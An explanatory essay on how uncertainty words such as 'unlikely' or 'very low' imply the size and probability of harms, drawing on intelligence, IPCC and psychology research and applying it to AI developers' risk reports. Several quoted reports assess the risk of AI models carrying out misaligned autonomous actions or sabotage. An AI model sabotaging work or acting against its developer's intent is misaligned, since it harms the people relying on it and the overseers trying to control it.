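# What uncertainty words imply about the size of AI capabilities and harms

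## What a complete risk statement contains

Companies that build advanced AI models publish assessments of how dangerous those models are. They often state their conclusions in verbal probabilities, which are words or phrases for how probable something is. For example, a company might write that a harm is "unlikely", that a risk is "very low", or that it "cannot rule out" a capability. Readers can also infer from such a phrase how large the harm would be, even when the writer has given no size. This inferred size is the phrase's implied magnitude. Intelligence analysts worried about such wording in the 1950s, climate scientists later drew up rules for it, and psychologists have run many experiments on how people read it.

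*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, October 2025) contains a typical sentence. It concludes that the deployed models of Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, posed "very low, but not fully negligible, risk of misaligned autonomous actions" that would "substantially contribute to later catastrophic outcomes". Misaligned actions are ones that go against what the developer intended.

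A reader can gather that the writers were a little worried. But "very low" could mean one in a hundred or one in a million. "Not fully negligible" doesn't set a clear minimum probability, because whether a chance is negligible depends on the stakes. Most people would ignore a one-in-a-million chance of losing a day's work, but fewer would ignore the same chance of a pandemic. The phrase therefore already includes a judgment about the size of the harm, which the sentence describes only as "catastrophic". The reader also can't tell how large a "substantial" contribution is, how many years "later" covers, or how sure the writers were.

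Sentences like this appear in several kinds of document. Developers publish a system card (some say "model card") with a model to report its tests, risks and safeguards. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026), for example, covers the model's usefulness in medicinal chemistry and genomics, tests in biology, chemistry, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement, and safeguards. A safety framework, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, is a developer's published policy on which capabilities or risks trigger which safeguards. Many of these triggers are capability thresholds, levels of dangerous ability at which a model needs stronger safeguards. Anthropic also publishes risk reports, which cover all its models together, including those it runs only internally, and assess safeguards along with capabilities. The February *Risk Report* (2026) rated the risk of sabotage by Anthropic's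 models "very low but not negligible" and the risk from novel chemical and biological weapons "low risk, but with substantial uncertainty".

### The parts of the statement

A complete risk statement has five parts: the event, its size, its probability, the period and population it covers, and the writer's confidence. In an invented example, a company writes, "We estimate a probability between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 that during 2027 someone, anywhere in the world, will kill more than 1,000 people with a biological weapon they could not have made without our models. We have low confidence in this range because it rests on two small trials."

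The probability in a risk statement depends on the size of the harm. If the writer changes 1,000 deaths to a million, the probability has to fall. A developer could honestly put the chance of any deaths at 1% and the chance of a million deaths at 0.001%, and then call either figure "the risk". A reader given only the probability cannot tell which event it refers to.

Some readers will expect the law to have settled this. The EU's AI Act defines risk as a combination of the probability of harm and the severity of that harm. Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026), in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*, show that "probability", "severity" and even "combination" each allow several readings. The simplest way to combine the two is to multiply the size of each possible harm by its probability and add up the results, which gives the expected harm:

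Expected harm = Σ P(E) × s(E)

where P(E) is the probability of event E and s(E) is its severity. A 1-in-10 chance of 100 deaths has an expected harm of 10 deaths. So does a 1-in-100,000 chance of a million deaths. Someone planning hospital capacity or deciding whether to release a model would treat these two prospects very differently, and the product alone does not distinguish them.

Gasiola and colleagues make a related objection, that relying on expected harm can put an extreme harm in the "minimal risk" class just because it is improbable. They read the AI Act as putting severity first. Lawmakers prohibited police use of real-time remote biometric identification in public places, with some exceptions, because of what it does to people's rights, without asking how probable the harm was in each case. If that reading is right, a regulator needs the size of a harm stated separately from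 its probability, and before it.

A size can also be a ratio, in which case the reader needs a baseline. Anthropic said in February that it was giving priority to forms of sabotage that could cause a "very large increase" in the likelihood of a global catastrophe, and gave a proportional increase of 50% or more as an example. The 50% figure makes this much more informative than most such phrases, but the amount of added risk still depends on the starting probability. If the catastrophe has a probability of 0.1% to begin with, a 50% increase raises it to 0.15%. If the probability starts at 10%, the same increase raises it to 15%, which adds a hundred times as much risk.

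A complete risk statement specifies the population of AI systems it covers, because readers can't tell from "low" alone whether the writer means the risk one developer adds or the risk from the whole industry. Anthropic assesses both the risk its systems add to the risk from other developers' systems and the risk across the industry if every developer had similar models and practices. If ten companies offer equally capable models, withdrawing one of them may change very little, so the added risk from each company can be low while the risk from all ten together is high.

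Confidence is different from probability. A person can be highly confident that a fair coin has a 50% chance of landing heads, yet have no confidence in the 50% chance they give a candidate in a country they know nothing about. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate research, separates the two. Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues (2010), in *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report*, base confidence on the quality of the evidence and how well it agrees, and tell authors not to read it as a probability. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US intelligence agencies, goes further in its *Analytic Standards* (2015), which bars analysts from putting a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence.

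Low confidence can also raise the expected harm. Suppose a developer thinks the probability of some disaster is either 0.01% or 1%, with both equally plausible. The average is about 0.5%, fifty times the lower figure. So "low risk, but with substantial uncertainty" may describe a noticeably worse situation than "low risk", even if the writer's best single guess is the same in both. Gasiola and colleagues note that an assessor can report the upper end of the range to be cautious, or the lower end to avoid unnecessary regulation. The reader needs to know which end the assessor reported.

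A risk statement shouldn't have to include all five parts when the evidence doesn't support them. Mastrandrea and colleagues advise scientists to be as precise as their evidence allows. Scientists who know only the direction of a change should give that and explain their grounds, while those who know more should give an order of magnitude, a range, a probability or a full distribution. Similarly, a developer that cannot estimate the probability of a harm may still be able to say whether it means ten deaths or ten million. Mastrandrea and colleagues also ask for information on the tails, the improbable outcomes at the extremes, because those can have the largest effects.

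### Sherman Kent and the odds behind words

Sherman Kent's *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964) gives the classic example of a verbal probability being misunderstood. Kent sat on the Board of National Estimates, the CIA panel responsible for the US government's main intelligence forecasts. In March 1951, the Board estimated that a Soviet-bloc invasion of Yugoslavia that year was a "serious possibility". A few days later, the chairman of the State Department's planning staff asked Kent what odds the phrase stood for. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. The chairman was taken aback because he and his staff had assumed much lower odds.

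Kent then asked the other Board members what odds of an attack they had meant. The lowest answer was 20 to 80 and the highest was 80 to 20, although they had worked on the text together and approved its wording.

Kent and a colleague, the lawyer Max Foster, tried to standardize the vocabulary. They first attached numbers to eleven phrases, but gave this up because their evidence could not support such fine distinctions. They then started from the numbers and kept five levels: 93% for "almost certain", 75% for "probable", 50% for "chances about even", 30% for "probably not" and 7% for "almost certainly not", with margins of 5 to 12 points depending on the level. A 15% chance had no phrase on this chart, because "almost certainly not" went up to about 12% and "probably not" started at about 20%. Kent also listed "unlikely" as a synonym of "probably not", which was 30% on the chart, but in a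 note to readers he put "unlikely" at one in four.

"Possible" means only that an outcome is neither certain nor impossible. Kent wrote that in a race with ten horses, it is possible that any of them will win, even one with three legs. He therefore wanted analysts to use the word only for important matters on which they could give no odds, and never to modify it. "Serious possibility" broke this rule because "serious" suggests odds without giving any. The adjective may also suggest stakes. An invasion is serious whatever its probability, so a reader of the 1951 estimate could easily have thought "serious" described the invasion.

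Kent also noticed that an event's importance affects how its probability should be worded. In a footnote, he wrote that a 30% chance of something grave is highly significant, yet an analyst who follows the chart and calls it "improbable" will sound far more dismissive than intended.

Some of Kent's colleagues resisted his attempt at quantification. He called them "poets" and his own side "mathematicians". One accused him of giving language a bogus precision. Their best argument was that many readers are poets too, so an analyst who labours over exact meanings may communicate no better than one who conveys the general idea. Kent admitted this was true and said he deplored it. According to the CIA's later introduction to the essay, his attempt did not prevail.

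The same issue of the CIA's journal published survey evidence on the dispute. In *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, Wark asked 240 intelligence analysts and 63 policy officers to choose a percentage for each of 41 expressions. He counted a consensus when at least 70% of them came within 10 points of the most common answer. "Unlikely" met this standard, with a most common answer of 20% and 80% of analysts between 10% and 30%. "Possibly" did not, because only 53% of analysts were near the most common answer of 50%. For "serious possibility", just under half of the analysts agreed to within 10 points, and the main body of answers ranged from 25% to 95%. Policy officers, who acted on the estimates, tended to give lower percentages than the analysts who wrote them, and so saw less danger in the same words.

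Wark's survey was informal, and he suspected that some people who disliked numerical definitions had not replied. Even so, respondents agreed fairly well on what "probably" and "unlikely" meant, though they disagreed widely on "possibly". Words for size were harder to define numerically. When Wark asked what "considerable" meant as a quantity, 47% of respondents said that no range would fit, and the most common answer among the rest was 10 to 100. Similarly, 34% rejected every range for a "significant" portion.

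The disagreement continued after the Cold War. *Facilitating sender-receiver agreement in communicated probabilities* (Mandel and Irwin, 2021) reviews decades of later research in which different people turned the same phrase into different numbers. In the paper's own experiment with 1,202 participants, numerical ranges conveyed the intended probability better than words alone. The paper also reports that, on average, people prefer to give probabilities in words but receive them in numbers.

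### Two official scales that disagree

Official bodies eventually published tables matching uncertainty words to probabilities, as Kent had wanted. ODNI requires US analysts to use one set of terms, and the IPCC gives its authors a different set.

| Phrase | US intelligence (ODNI) | Climate panel (IPCC) |
|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance / exceptionally unlikely | 1–5% | 0–1% |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% | 0–10% |
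| Unlikely | 20–45% | 0–33% |
| Roughly even chance / about as likely as not | 45–55% | 33–66% |
| Likely | 55–80% | 66–100% |
| Very likely | 80–95% | 90–100% |
| Almost certain / virtually certain | 95–99% | 99–100% |

A US intelligence analyst would call an event with a 15% chance "very unlikely", while a climate scientist would call it "unlikely". If the chance were 3%, the climate scientist would call it "very unlikely", but the analyst would have to write "almost no chance". NATO's table, which Mandel and Irwin used in their experiment, defines "unlikely" as 10 to 40%.

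The two scales also differ in whether their bands overlap. The US bands do not, so a US analyst who calls an event "unlikely" sets both an upper limit on its probability and a lower limit of 20%. The IPCC's bands do overlap. Its "unlikely" extends down to zero and includes everything that is "very unlikely", so a climate scientist who uses the word sets only an upper limit.

Neither table is much use for the rarest disasters. The US scale stops at 1%, and the IPCC uses "exceptionally unlikely" for everything below that. For an event that would kill a million people, that phrase covers both a 1 in 200 chance, where the expected harm is 5,000 deaths, and a 1 in 200,000 chance, where it is 5 deaths.

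Developers' wording does not always fit these tables either. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) claims it is "very unlikely" that the company has failed to detect severe and pervasive misalignment. That phrase means a probability of up to 20% on the US table and up to 10% on the IPCC's. The same chapter gives supporting arguments that such misalignment is "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely", and neither table includes "somewhat unlikely". Several arguments of that strength can together justify "very unlikely", provided they would not all fail for the same reason.

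Mastrandrea and colleagues warn IPCC authors of evidence that readers adjust their interpretation of likelihood words to the size of the consequences they have in mind, a problem that no table removes. Likelihood words can also influence what size of outcome readers imagine, since people tend to attach words such as "unlikely" to the largest outcomes in a range, which psychologists call the extremity effect.

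### Improbable per use, probable per year

Even an exact number can mislead readers who do not know what it measures. Gasiola and colleagues give the example of a forecaster who announces a 40% chance of rain. This could mean that it rained at some point on 40% of similar days in the past. It could also mean that it will rain for about 40% of the day, in which case the chance of some rain before midnight is close to 100%. Or the forecaster might be sure it will rain, but expect rain over only 40% of the area.

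AI systems raise the same problem on a large scale, because so many people use them so often. The chance that any one interaction causes harm is usually low. The chance that some interaction causes harm during the year is much higher, since it builds up across users and over time. If each use carries the same probability p, and the uses are independent of one another, the probability of at least one harmful use in n uses is

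1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

which for small p is very close to 1 − e^(−np).

The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* gives a realistic n for a single group of users, contractors working for one company, over eleven months. The per-chat probabilities below are invented and represent the chance of any serious harm.

| Chance of harm per chat | Chance of at least one harm in 133 million chats | US phrase | IPCC phrase |
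|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 billion | 1.3% | almost no chance | very unlikely |
| 1 in 1 billion | 12.5% | very unlikely | unlikely |
| 1 in 100 million | 74% | likely | likely |

If each chat has a 1 in 100 million chance of causing the harm, a developer could accurately say both that a given chat is exceptionally unlikely to cause it and that the harm is likely to occur within the year. To keep the probability for the year below 1%, the chance per chat would have to be under about 1 in 13 billion.

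The assumption that chats are independent is doubtful. If the harm requires a rare person with both skill and intent, the dangerous chats will cluster around a few people, and 133 million chats will amount to far fewer than 133 million separate chances. However the chats cluster, the overall probability cannot exceed n × p, which is 13.3% in the middle row of the table, or fall below p. Those limits are so far apart that converting a per-use probability into a yearly one requires some information about who the users are. Clustering does not change the expected number of harmful chats, which is 0.133 in that row.

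Measuring p is harder still. Gasiola and colleagues name the use of AI to create a bioweapon as an event too rare or too far in the future to measure directly. An assessor who relies only on observed frequencies may put the probability of an event that has never happened at zero, while one who updates a prior estimate with the same data will get a figure above zero. Gasiola and colleagues fear that companies will choose whichever interpretation suits them, which they call "risk hacking", and that a company using observed frequencies would even have a reason to collect less data. They recommend that regulators require estimates under more than one interpretation. For a model with many users, that would mean at least a figure per interaction and a figure per year.

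## Which outcome a probability word brings to mind

Kent and Wark asked people what percentage a word such as "possible" stood for, and most psychologists who later studied verbal probabilities did the same. The question works well for an event that either happens or doesn't, like an invasion, but less well for quantities. The sea can rise by 30 centimetres or by a metre, so someone who hears that a rise is "possible" has to guess the amount as well as the odds.

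In the early 2010s the psychologists Teigen, Filkuková and Juanchich began showing people a range of outcomes, with how often each one occurred, and asking which outcome a given probability word describes. They call this the "which outcome" method, and its results often contradict the percentages people give for the same words.

### The battery experiment

The standard example uses laptop batteries. *Top scores are possible, bottom scores are certain* (Juanchich, Teigen and Gourdon, 2013) uses a version in which participants see a bar chart of how many batteries of one brand lasted 1.5, 2, 2.5, 3 and 3.5 hours. Most were in the middle, and only 5 to 10% were at either extreme. Participants then complete a sentence such as "It is possible that the battery will last ... hours".

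The researchers had already asked 43 Norwegian psychology students to express probability words as percentages. On average, the students put "possible" at 53% and "certain" at 92%. By those figures, both words should describe the middle of the chart, because no other bar is close to either percentage. But when 50 people recruited online completed the sentences for batteries, shrinking jeans and a diet, 76 to 80% gave the lowest value as "certain" and 73 to 77% gave the highest as "possible".

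Participants could also add "at least", "around", "exactly" or "up to" before their number. For the battery, 79% of those who added one of these to the "certain" sentence chose "at least", and 72% of those who added one to the "possible" sentence chose "up to". Almost nobody chose "exactly".

The answers for "certain" make sense if people read it as "at least". Every battery that lasts 3 hours has also lasted 1.5 hours, so if the test is a fair guide, a battery is certain to last at least 1.5 hours, even though few last exactly that long. Reading "possible" as "up to" doesn't justify the answers for that word in the same way. If 5% of batteries last 3.5 hours and none last longer, the chance of getting 3.5 hours is 5%, whether the speaker means "exactly" or "at least". A listener who takes "possible" to mean about even odds will overestimate that chance tenfold. This seems to happen. Juanchich,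 Sirota and Teigen (2023), in *People prefer to predict middle, most likely quantitative outcomes*, note that people in past studies attached words like "possible" to extreme outcomes and overestimated how probable those outcomes were.

"Certain" can mislead in the other direction. A forecaster who says it will certainly rain 2 millimetres tomorrow probably means 2 millimetres or more. A listener who takes the forecast literally will expect a light shower.

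Ordinary verbs have this effect too. Teigen's review *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* reports that people answer 1.5 hours when asked how long a battery "will" last and 3.5 hours when asked how long it "can" last.

### "Unlikely" and outcomes off the chart

*What is a "likely" amount?* (Teigen, Juanchich and Løhre, 2022) reports that participants in earlier studies found it most natural to call a battery life of 4 hours "unlikely", although no battery on the chart lasted that long. People usually put "unlikely" at about 20%, so either end of the chart would have been a fairly good match. The European Food Safety Authority's *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* (2019) describes a similar result for exams, in which people picked as "improbable" a grade that no student had yet received rather than one that a few students had.

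The extremity effect is strongest here. Researchers sometimes describe these answers as outcomes with a 0% probability, which is a little unfair to participants. A test of 100 batteries cannot rule out that some battery would last 4 hours, and a participant who picks 4 hours may be thinking of a 1% chance. But 1% is still far below the 20% at which "unlikely" starts on the US intelligence scale.

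The best figures on "unlikely" come from *Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science* (Juanchich, Teigen and colleagues, 2025), which reports eight preregistered experiments with 4,150 participants in total. In the first, 301 UK residents each did four short tasks about climate forecasts, and each forecast used one of four phrases at random. In one task, participants looked at projections of sea-level rise by 2100, ranging from about 0.3 to 1 metre, and chose an amount to complete the forecast.

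| Phrase | Average percentage given | Gave a reason against the event | Chose an amount outside the range | Thought the scientist disagreed with colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlikely | 19% | 91% | 61% | 53% |
| The likelihood is low | 18% | 86% | 40% | 35% |
| There is a small probability | 15% | 43% | 21% | 26% |
| There is a small possibility | 15% | 21% | 23% | 22% |

People gave very similar percentages for the four phrases, and the small differences could easily be due to chance. The phrases differ a great deal on the other measures. Most people asked to name an "unlikely" rise chose one outside the projected range, usually above a metre, though a rise of almost nothing also counted as outside it. Only about a fifth did so for "a small probability".

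In a second experiment, with 481 UK residents, the researchers used a simpler chart that showed how many climate models supported each amount. For "unlikely", 60% chose an amount outside the range, compared with 11% for "a small possibility". The 86% of participants who correctly answered every question testing their understanding of the chart chose outlying amounts just as often as the rest, so poor chart-reading doesn't explain the gap.

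### Directionality

The table's column of reasons measures directionality, which is whether a phrase draws attention to an outcome happening or not happening. Psychologists test for it by asking people to finish a sentence. Most people finish "It is unlikely there will be a flood, because" with a reason against a flood, such as the distance to the river, and "There is a small possibility of a flood, because" with a reason for one. "Unlikely" has negative directionality and "a small possibility" has positive directionality, even though people give both about the same percentage.

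A phrase can be negative without a "not" or an "un-". For example, 86% of participants gave a reason against the event when given "the likelihood is low". "A small probability" is harder to classify, since 43% gave a reason against. In a conference poster on an experiment with 436 people, Jenkins (2018) suspected that "small chance" is similarly ambiguous.

Directionality is separate from the extremity effect. People associate the positive phrase "possible" with the top of the range, but they often associate the negative phrase "unlikely" with something beyond it. The wording of a small probability seems to affect whether people stay within the outcomes that the evidence supports.

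The wording also changes what people think of the speaker. For the last column of the table, participants imagined a televised discussion in which one climate scientist comments on a temperature rise of 3 °C. If the scientist described the rise as "unlikely", 53% thought the scientist disagreed with the others on the panel, compared with 22% for "a small possibility". A panel discussion may lead people to expect an argument, so Juanchich and colleagues repeated the test with newspaper headlines and then IPCC statements. In the IPCC version, 802 people estimated how many out of 100 climate scientists would agree. The average was 42 for "unlikely" to reach 3 °C, 59 for "a small probability" and 62 for "a 10–33% probability". When the statement instead said that warming was "likely" to stay below 3 °C, the average was 40.

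A participant who expects a lot of warming may doubt that scientists would call it unlikely, and so give a low number because the claim looks wrong. A later experiment in the series, with 873 people, gives some support to this explanation. "Unlikely" lowered perceived agreement about temperature when participants already expected warming to exceed the forecast amount. When the amount was higher than they expected, the wording made no clear difference. For changes in winter rainfall, which participants knew less about, the wording had no significant effect on perceived agreement overall.

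The evidence is mixed on whether negative wording makes people less worried. In the IPCC experiment, people were about equally concerned whichever statement they read. One participant said the negative version could cause alarm because it sounded like a denial of how serious the problem was. In the experiment with 873 people, however, "a small probability" caused more concern than "unlikely".

*Negations in climate-change uncertainty lexicon affect framing perspective, decision making and trust* (Juanchich, Shepherd and Sirota, 2020) provides some evidence that wording affects decisions. In a computer game, players had to decide whether to evacuate an area at risk of a landslide. Fewer evacuated when they read that a landslide was "unlikely" than when they read that it had "a small probability". They found the negative wording more useful for making a decision, but they trusted the positive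 wording more and, after a wrong decision, blamed the forecasters less for using it.

A reader told that a disaster is "unlikely" may picture a larger disaster than the writer meant and also take it less seriously. Juanchich and colleagues think these effects are connected, because an outcome that seems outlandish is easier to dismiss. They recommend using "a small probability" for improbable outcomes supported by evidence and reserving "unlikely" for claims that should be dismissed, such as the claim that current climate change is natural.

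### "Likely" goes to the middle

Some probability words pull people towards the extremes, but people use "likely" for typical amounts. In six studies with 2,228 participants, Teigen and colleagues found that people call an amount "likely" if it is near the peak of the distribution, even when its probability is low.

Most of the studies used a cost forecast for a Norwegian road, in which the most probable cost was about £105 million. In one, some participants saw a chart of the forecast and judged whether each of four cost ranges was "likely" or "not likely".

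| Cost range | Probability on the chart | Called it "likely" |
|---|---|---|
| Under £80 million | 17% | 24% |
| £100–110 million | 15% | 88% |
| £90–120 million | 42% | 95% |
| Over £130 million | 18% | 28% |

None of these ranges has a probability above 50%, so none is "likely" on the US and IPCC scales. No participant rated all four as not likely. Nearly everyone called the £100–110 million range likely, though it was the least probable of the four.

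People then overestimate the probability of the amounts they think of as likely. A separate group in the same study gave percentages for these ranges, and their average for £100–110 million was 55%, although the chart showed 15%. In another of the studies, printing the percentage above every bar hardly helped. Of the 43 people who chose the middle bar alone as the "likely" cost, only ten gave its probability as 15 or 16%, and most gave more than 50%.

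People's existing beliefs about a subject can also lead them to apply "likely" to outcomes away from the middle of the range. When 72 Norwegian students judged similar ranges, 75% called the middle range "probable", and almost as many, 72%, said the same of a cost above £120 million. Teigen and colleagues suggest that the students expected public projects to go over budget.

### Adding a number

The extremity effect largely disappears when a sentence gives a number instead of a probability word. In 2013, Juanchich and colleagues had 94 people complete sentences like "There is around a 50% chance that a battery will last ... hours". For 50%, 92% of the answers came from the middle of the range, whereas most people had chosen the maximum for "possible". For 90%, 73% of the answers came from the middle. Answers for a 10% chance split between the low end (39%) and the high end (43%). Both are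 roughly right, since about 10% of outcomes were at each end.

Many official bodies recommend giving both a word and a number. Jenkins, Harris and Lark (2018), in *Understanding 'Unlikely (20% Likelihood)' or '20% Likelihood (Unlikely)' Outcomes*, tested whether this removes the preference for extreme outcomes. Across four experiments, they compared the word alone, the number alone, and both together in each order. They used outcomes with real consequences, unlike battery life, and included distributions that were not bell-shaped. People still preferred extreme outcomes, including ones above the maximum, whether "unlikely" appeared alone or was followed by 20%.

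According to the food safety guidance, the extremity effect disappeared in these experiments when the number came before the word, and people's answers fell about evenly above and below the correct one. Readers seem to give most weight to whatever comes first, so "20% (unlikely)" may be clearer than "unlikely (20%)".

People who saw only a number also made errors, tending to answer below the correct value. This may explain a result in a conference paper from Jenkins's group, *'Unlikely' Outcomes Might Never Occur, But What About 'Unlikely (20% Chance)' Outcomes?*. People who saw the word and the number together leaned towards the top of the range, yet their estimates were more accurate than those of people who saw only the number. If "unlikely" leads people to answer too high, that error could partly cancel the tendency to answer too low with a number, but this would be luck and might not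 happen with a different chart.

Giving a number can also protect a forecaster's credibility. An event with a 20% chance happens one time in five, and when it does, people may decide that the forecaster was wrong. Jenkins, Harris and Lark, in *When unlikely outcomes occur*, found that forecasters who had given a number kept most of their credibility in this situation.

### Why people answer this way

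The preference for extreme values depends on the probability word and doesn't reflect a general liking for extremes. Juanchich and colleagues tested this in 2023 by having people make predictions from a distribution, and found that participants preferred middle values.

The task may also force strange answers. No single value on the battery chart is certain, so a participant who has to name a "certain" value might reinterpret the question. But that participant could have chosen the tallest bar, as most people did when the sentence said 90%. And "possible" doesn't raise this problem, because every value on the chart is possible.

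People tend to choose the top value even when it is the most common one, so rarity can't be the only reason they choose it. Juanchich, Teigen and Gourdon gave 59 Norwegian students charts that sloped steadily up or down. On the upward chart, 3.5 hours was the most common battery life, and 87% chose it as the "possible" one. On the downward chart, where it was the rarest, 93% did. Frequency also matters somewhat. In a test on 95 British students with U-shaped charts, 90% chose the maximum as "possible" when the taller peak was at the high end, but only 54% did when it was at the low end.

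The researchers favour an explanation based on what is worth mentioning. Someone who knows the batteries last at least 1.5 hours learns nothing from hearing that one could possibly last 1.5 hours, but does learn something from hearing the longest time one could last. If they are right, the effect should depend on larger amounts including smaller ones, as a battery that lasts 3.5 hours has also lasted 1.5. Two of their results support this explanation.

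One scenario concerned how long a letter takes to get from Norway to the United States. A fast letter and a slow one are both remarkable, and among people who saw the upward-sloping chart, 47% completed the "possible" sentence with the shortest time and 40% with the longest. The other scenario used categories, which can't be ranked by size. A man has won a car, and 65% of the cars are black, 20% grey, 10% red and 5% white. When asked for a "possible" colour, 84% of participants said black, the most common.

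With "entirely possible," however, the share who chose white increased from 13% to 32%. The researchers suspect that speakers add "entirely" to insist that an improbable outcome deserves attention.

Contrast with expectations explains "unlikely" better than the need to say something worth mentioning, which gives no reason to pick an outcome outside the range. Juanchich, Teigen and Villejoubert had earlier found that people were more likely to describe a 30% chance as "unlikely" if someone had just estimated 50%, and as "a chance" if someone had just estimated 10%. People therefore use "unlikely" to bring an estimate down. A listener may suppose that someone has made an exaggerated claim, and picture an outcome large enough to warrant the correction.

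The 2025 sea-level results give this some support. Of the people who chose an amount outside the range, 46% also thought the scientist disagreed with colleagues, compared with 30% of those who stayed inside it. The difference is modest and can't show whether one impression causes the other. *Adapting Scenario Planning to Create an Expectation for Surprises* (Derbyshire, 2025) reports a related result from an exercise in which people assigned values to extreme future outcomes. The word "surprising" led to more extreme values than "probable" or "plausible", which did not differ from each other. "Surprising" refers explicitly to what people expect, so the result fits the explanation, but it doesn't prove that "unlikely" works the same way.

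### How far the results reach

Nearly all the participants were students or members of the public who answered online questionnaires, and about 90% of the people in two of the 2013 student samples were women. People who read risk assessments for a living might respond differently. Juanchich and colleagues say researchers still need to test the effects of directionality on climate scientists and policymakers.

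The topics were mostly household products, building costs and the climate. More importantly, the participants could nearly always see the range of outcomes. Someone reading about the dangers of an AI model usually has no chart and has to imagine the largest outcome.

The task also asks people to choose a number that a speaker would use, not to say what they understand when they read a phrase without a number. Most of the evidence for the extremity effect concerns how people complete sentences in this way, though it is reasonable to expect their interpretations to match, since people generally interpret words the way they use them.

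### A prediction about "uplift"

Uplift is how much a model improves a person's performance at a harmful task, such as making a biological weapon. None of the experiments above used a sentence like "the model could possibly provide uplift", so what follows is a prediction.

The effect should appear for uplift because a larger amount includes every smaller one. A model that makes someone ten times faster has also made them at least twice as fast. "Possibly" is a form of "possible", which people pair with "up to", and "could" is close to "can", which they treat the same way. Readers would therefore probably imagine an amount of uplift near the top of whatever range they have in mind. If the wording were "will likely provide uplift", they would probably imagine a more typical amount, so the less confident wording would suggest greater harm.

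Readers would also disagree about the size, because their ranges differ. A biologist who thinks a model can save an expert a few weeks at most would read the sentence as a claim about a few weeks. Someone who has read that AI could let a novice start a pandemic might think of a pandemic. If this second reader also takes "possibly" to mean about even odds, as the Norwegian students did with "possible", they will infer an expected harm far greater than the writer intended.

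The prediction could fail because some readers may treat uplift as something a model either provides or doesn't. They would then think about how likely uplift is, but not how much there would be. A researcher could test this by having some people read a sentence with "could possibly" and others read it with "will likely", then asking which amount of uplift the writer had in mind. The options could range from a little time saved on background reading to complete guidance for a beginner. If both groups chose about the same amounts, the extremity effect would not extend to this kind of sentence.

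## "Unlikely to exceed" and other one-sided limits

A one-sided limit gives only an upper or only a lower bound, such as "fewer than 1%" or "at least 50". A writer who fears that readers will imagine too large a harm can state an upper limit, as in "deaths are unlikely to exceed 100".

"Unlikely to exceed 100" means that the probability of more than 100 deaths is small. It doesn't specify how small, and official scales define "unlikely" differently. The European Food Safety Authority's scale puts it at 10 to 33%, according to Teigen's review *Dimensions of uncertainty communication*. On that scale, the reassuring sentence could mean a one-in-five chance of more than 100 deaths, which would alarm many readers.

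The reader also doesn't learn how far above 100 the deaths could go. The phrase fits a harm whose worst case is 110 deaths as well as one whose worst case is ten million.

### The same limit with different tails

Suppose a developer compares three possible harms, each with exactly a 5% chance of killing more than 100 people. They differ only in the tail, which is how the probability falls as the number of deaths rises past 100.

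The first harm has an exponential tail. If X is the number of deaths,

P(X > x) = e^(−λx), with λ = ln(20)/100 ≈ 0.03

Each additional 100 deaths divides the probability by 20, so the chance of more than 200 deaths is 0.25%. When the toll passes 100, the average toll is 100 + 1/λ, or about 133.

The other two harms have Pareto tails, which fall much more slowly:

P(X > x) = 0.05 × (100/x)^α, for x of 100 or more

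If the toll has a power-law tail above the limit of 100, each doubling of the toll divides the probability of exceeding it by the same factor, about 2.8 if the exponent α is 1.5 and about 2.1 if α is 1.1. When the toll exceeds the limit, its average is 100 × α/(α − 1).

| Tail | Median toll beyond the limit | Average toll beyond the limit | Chance of more than 1,000 deaths | Expected deaths from tolls above 100 |
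|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 123 | 133 | 1 in 10 trillion | 6.7 |
| Pareto, α = 1.5 | 159 | 300 | 1 in 630 | 15 |
| Pareto, α = 1.1 | 188 | 1,100 | 1 in 250 | 55 |

The last column is 5% of the average toll beyond the limit. The heaviest tail adds about eight times as many expected deaths as the exponential one, although "a 5% chance of exceeding 100" is true of both. Tolls of 100 or less also add to the expected harm. If all three harms follow the exponential distribution up to the limit, these tolls add about 27 expected deaths to each, for totals of 33, 42 and 82.

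The medians are much closer together than the averages. With any of these tails, at least half of the disasters that pass the limit kill fewer than 200 people, so an analyst with records of only a few such disasters would struggle to tell the tails apart. With α = 1.1, about 1 in 160 of these disasters kills more than 10,000 people, but those account for 63% of the average.

A Pareto tail has no maximum, but the toll cannot exceed the world's population of about 8 billion. Capping it there lowers the last average from 1,100 to about 940. The cap matters more for even heavier tails, because without it the average is infinite when α is 1 or less.

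Nobody has enough data to know which tail fits the harms AI might enable. The harm from a contagious disease could plausibly have a heavy tail, since each infection can cause more. A toxic chemical mostly harms the people it reaches directly, so an enormous toll is harder to produce.

A vague "unlikely" adds to the uncertainty. On the IPCC's scale, a writer could use "unlikely to exceed 100 deaths" for either a 1% or a 30% chance of passing that limit. If deaths average 133 when the limit is passed, a 1% chance adds 1.3 expected deaths. If they average 1,100, a 30% chance adds 330.

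Giving a second limit would help a lot, because it would help distinguish between the possible tails. The chance of more than 10,000 deaths is about 1 in 3,200 with the heaviest tail, 1 in 20,000 with α = 1.5, and practically zero with the exponential tail. A writer could also give the average toll in cases that exceed the limit, which risk managers in finance call the expected shortfall.

### How people read a single limit

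Taken literally, "at least 1.5 degrees" of warming includes 16 degrees. Teigen's review argues that listeners expect something much closer to the limit, such as 1.7, because a speaker who expected a much larger rise would have named a higher number. The argument relies on the philosopher Paul Grice's rule that speakers should give as much information as the conversation needs.

By the same reasoning, a reader of "unlikely to exceed 100 deaths" might suppose that the writer expects 80 or 90. But the writer may expect five deaths and have chosen 100 to be safe. The extremity effect would favour the second reading, since people tend to use "unlikely" for amounts beyond the range they expect. The two findings predict different readings of this phrase, and only an experiment on it could show which has more influence.

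Whether a limit includes the stated number can also change what people infer. "At least" and "at most" include it, while "more than" and "less than" exclude it. In experiments from 2007, which the review summarizes, Teigen, Halberg and Fostervold found that people usually inferred a narrower range from the inclusive wording, mainly for fixed but unknown quantities, such as the distance between two cities. For quantities that vary, such as air fares between those cities, people inferred a wider range from the inclusive wording.

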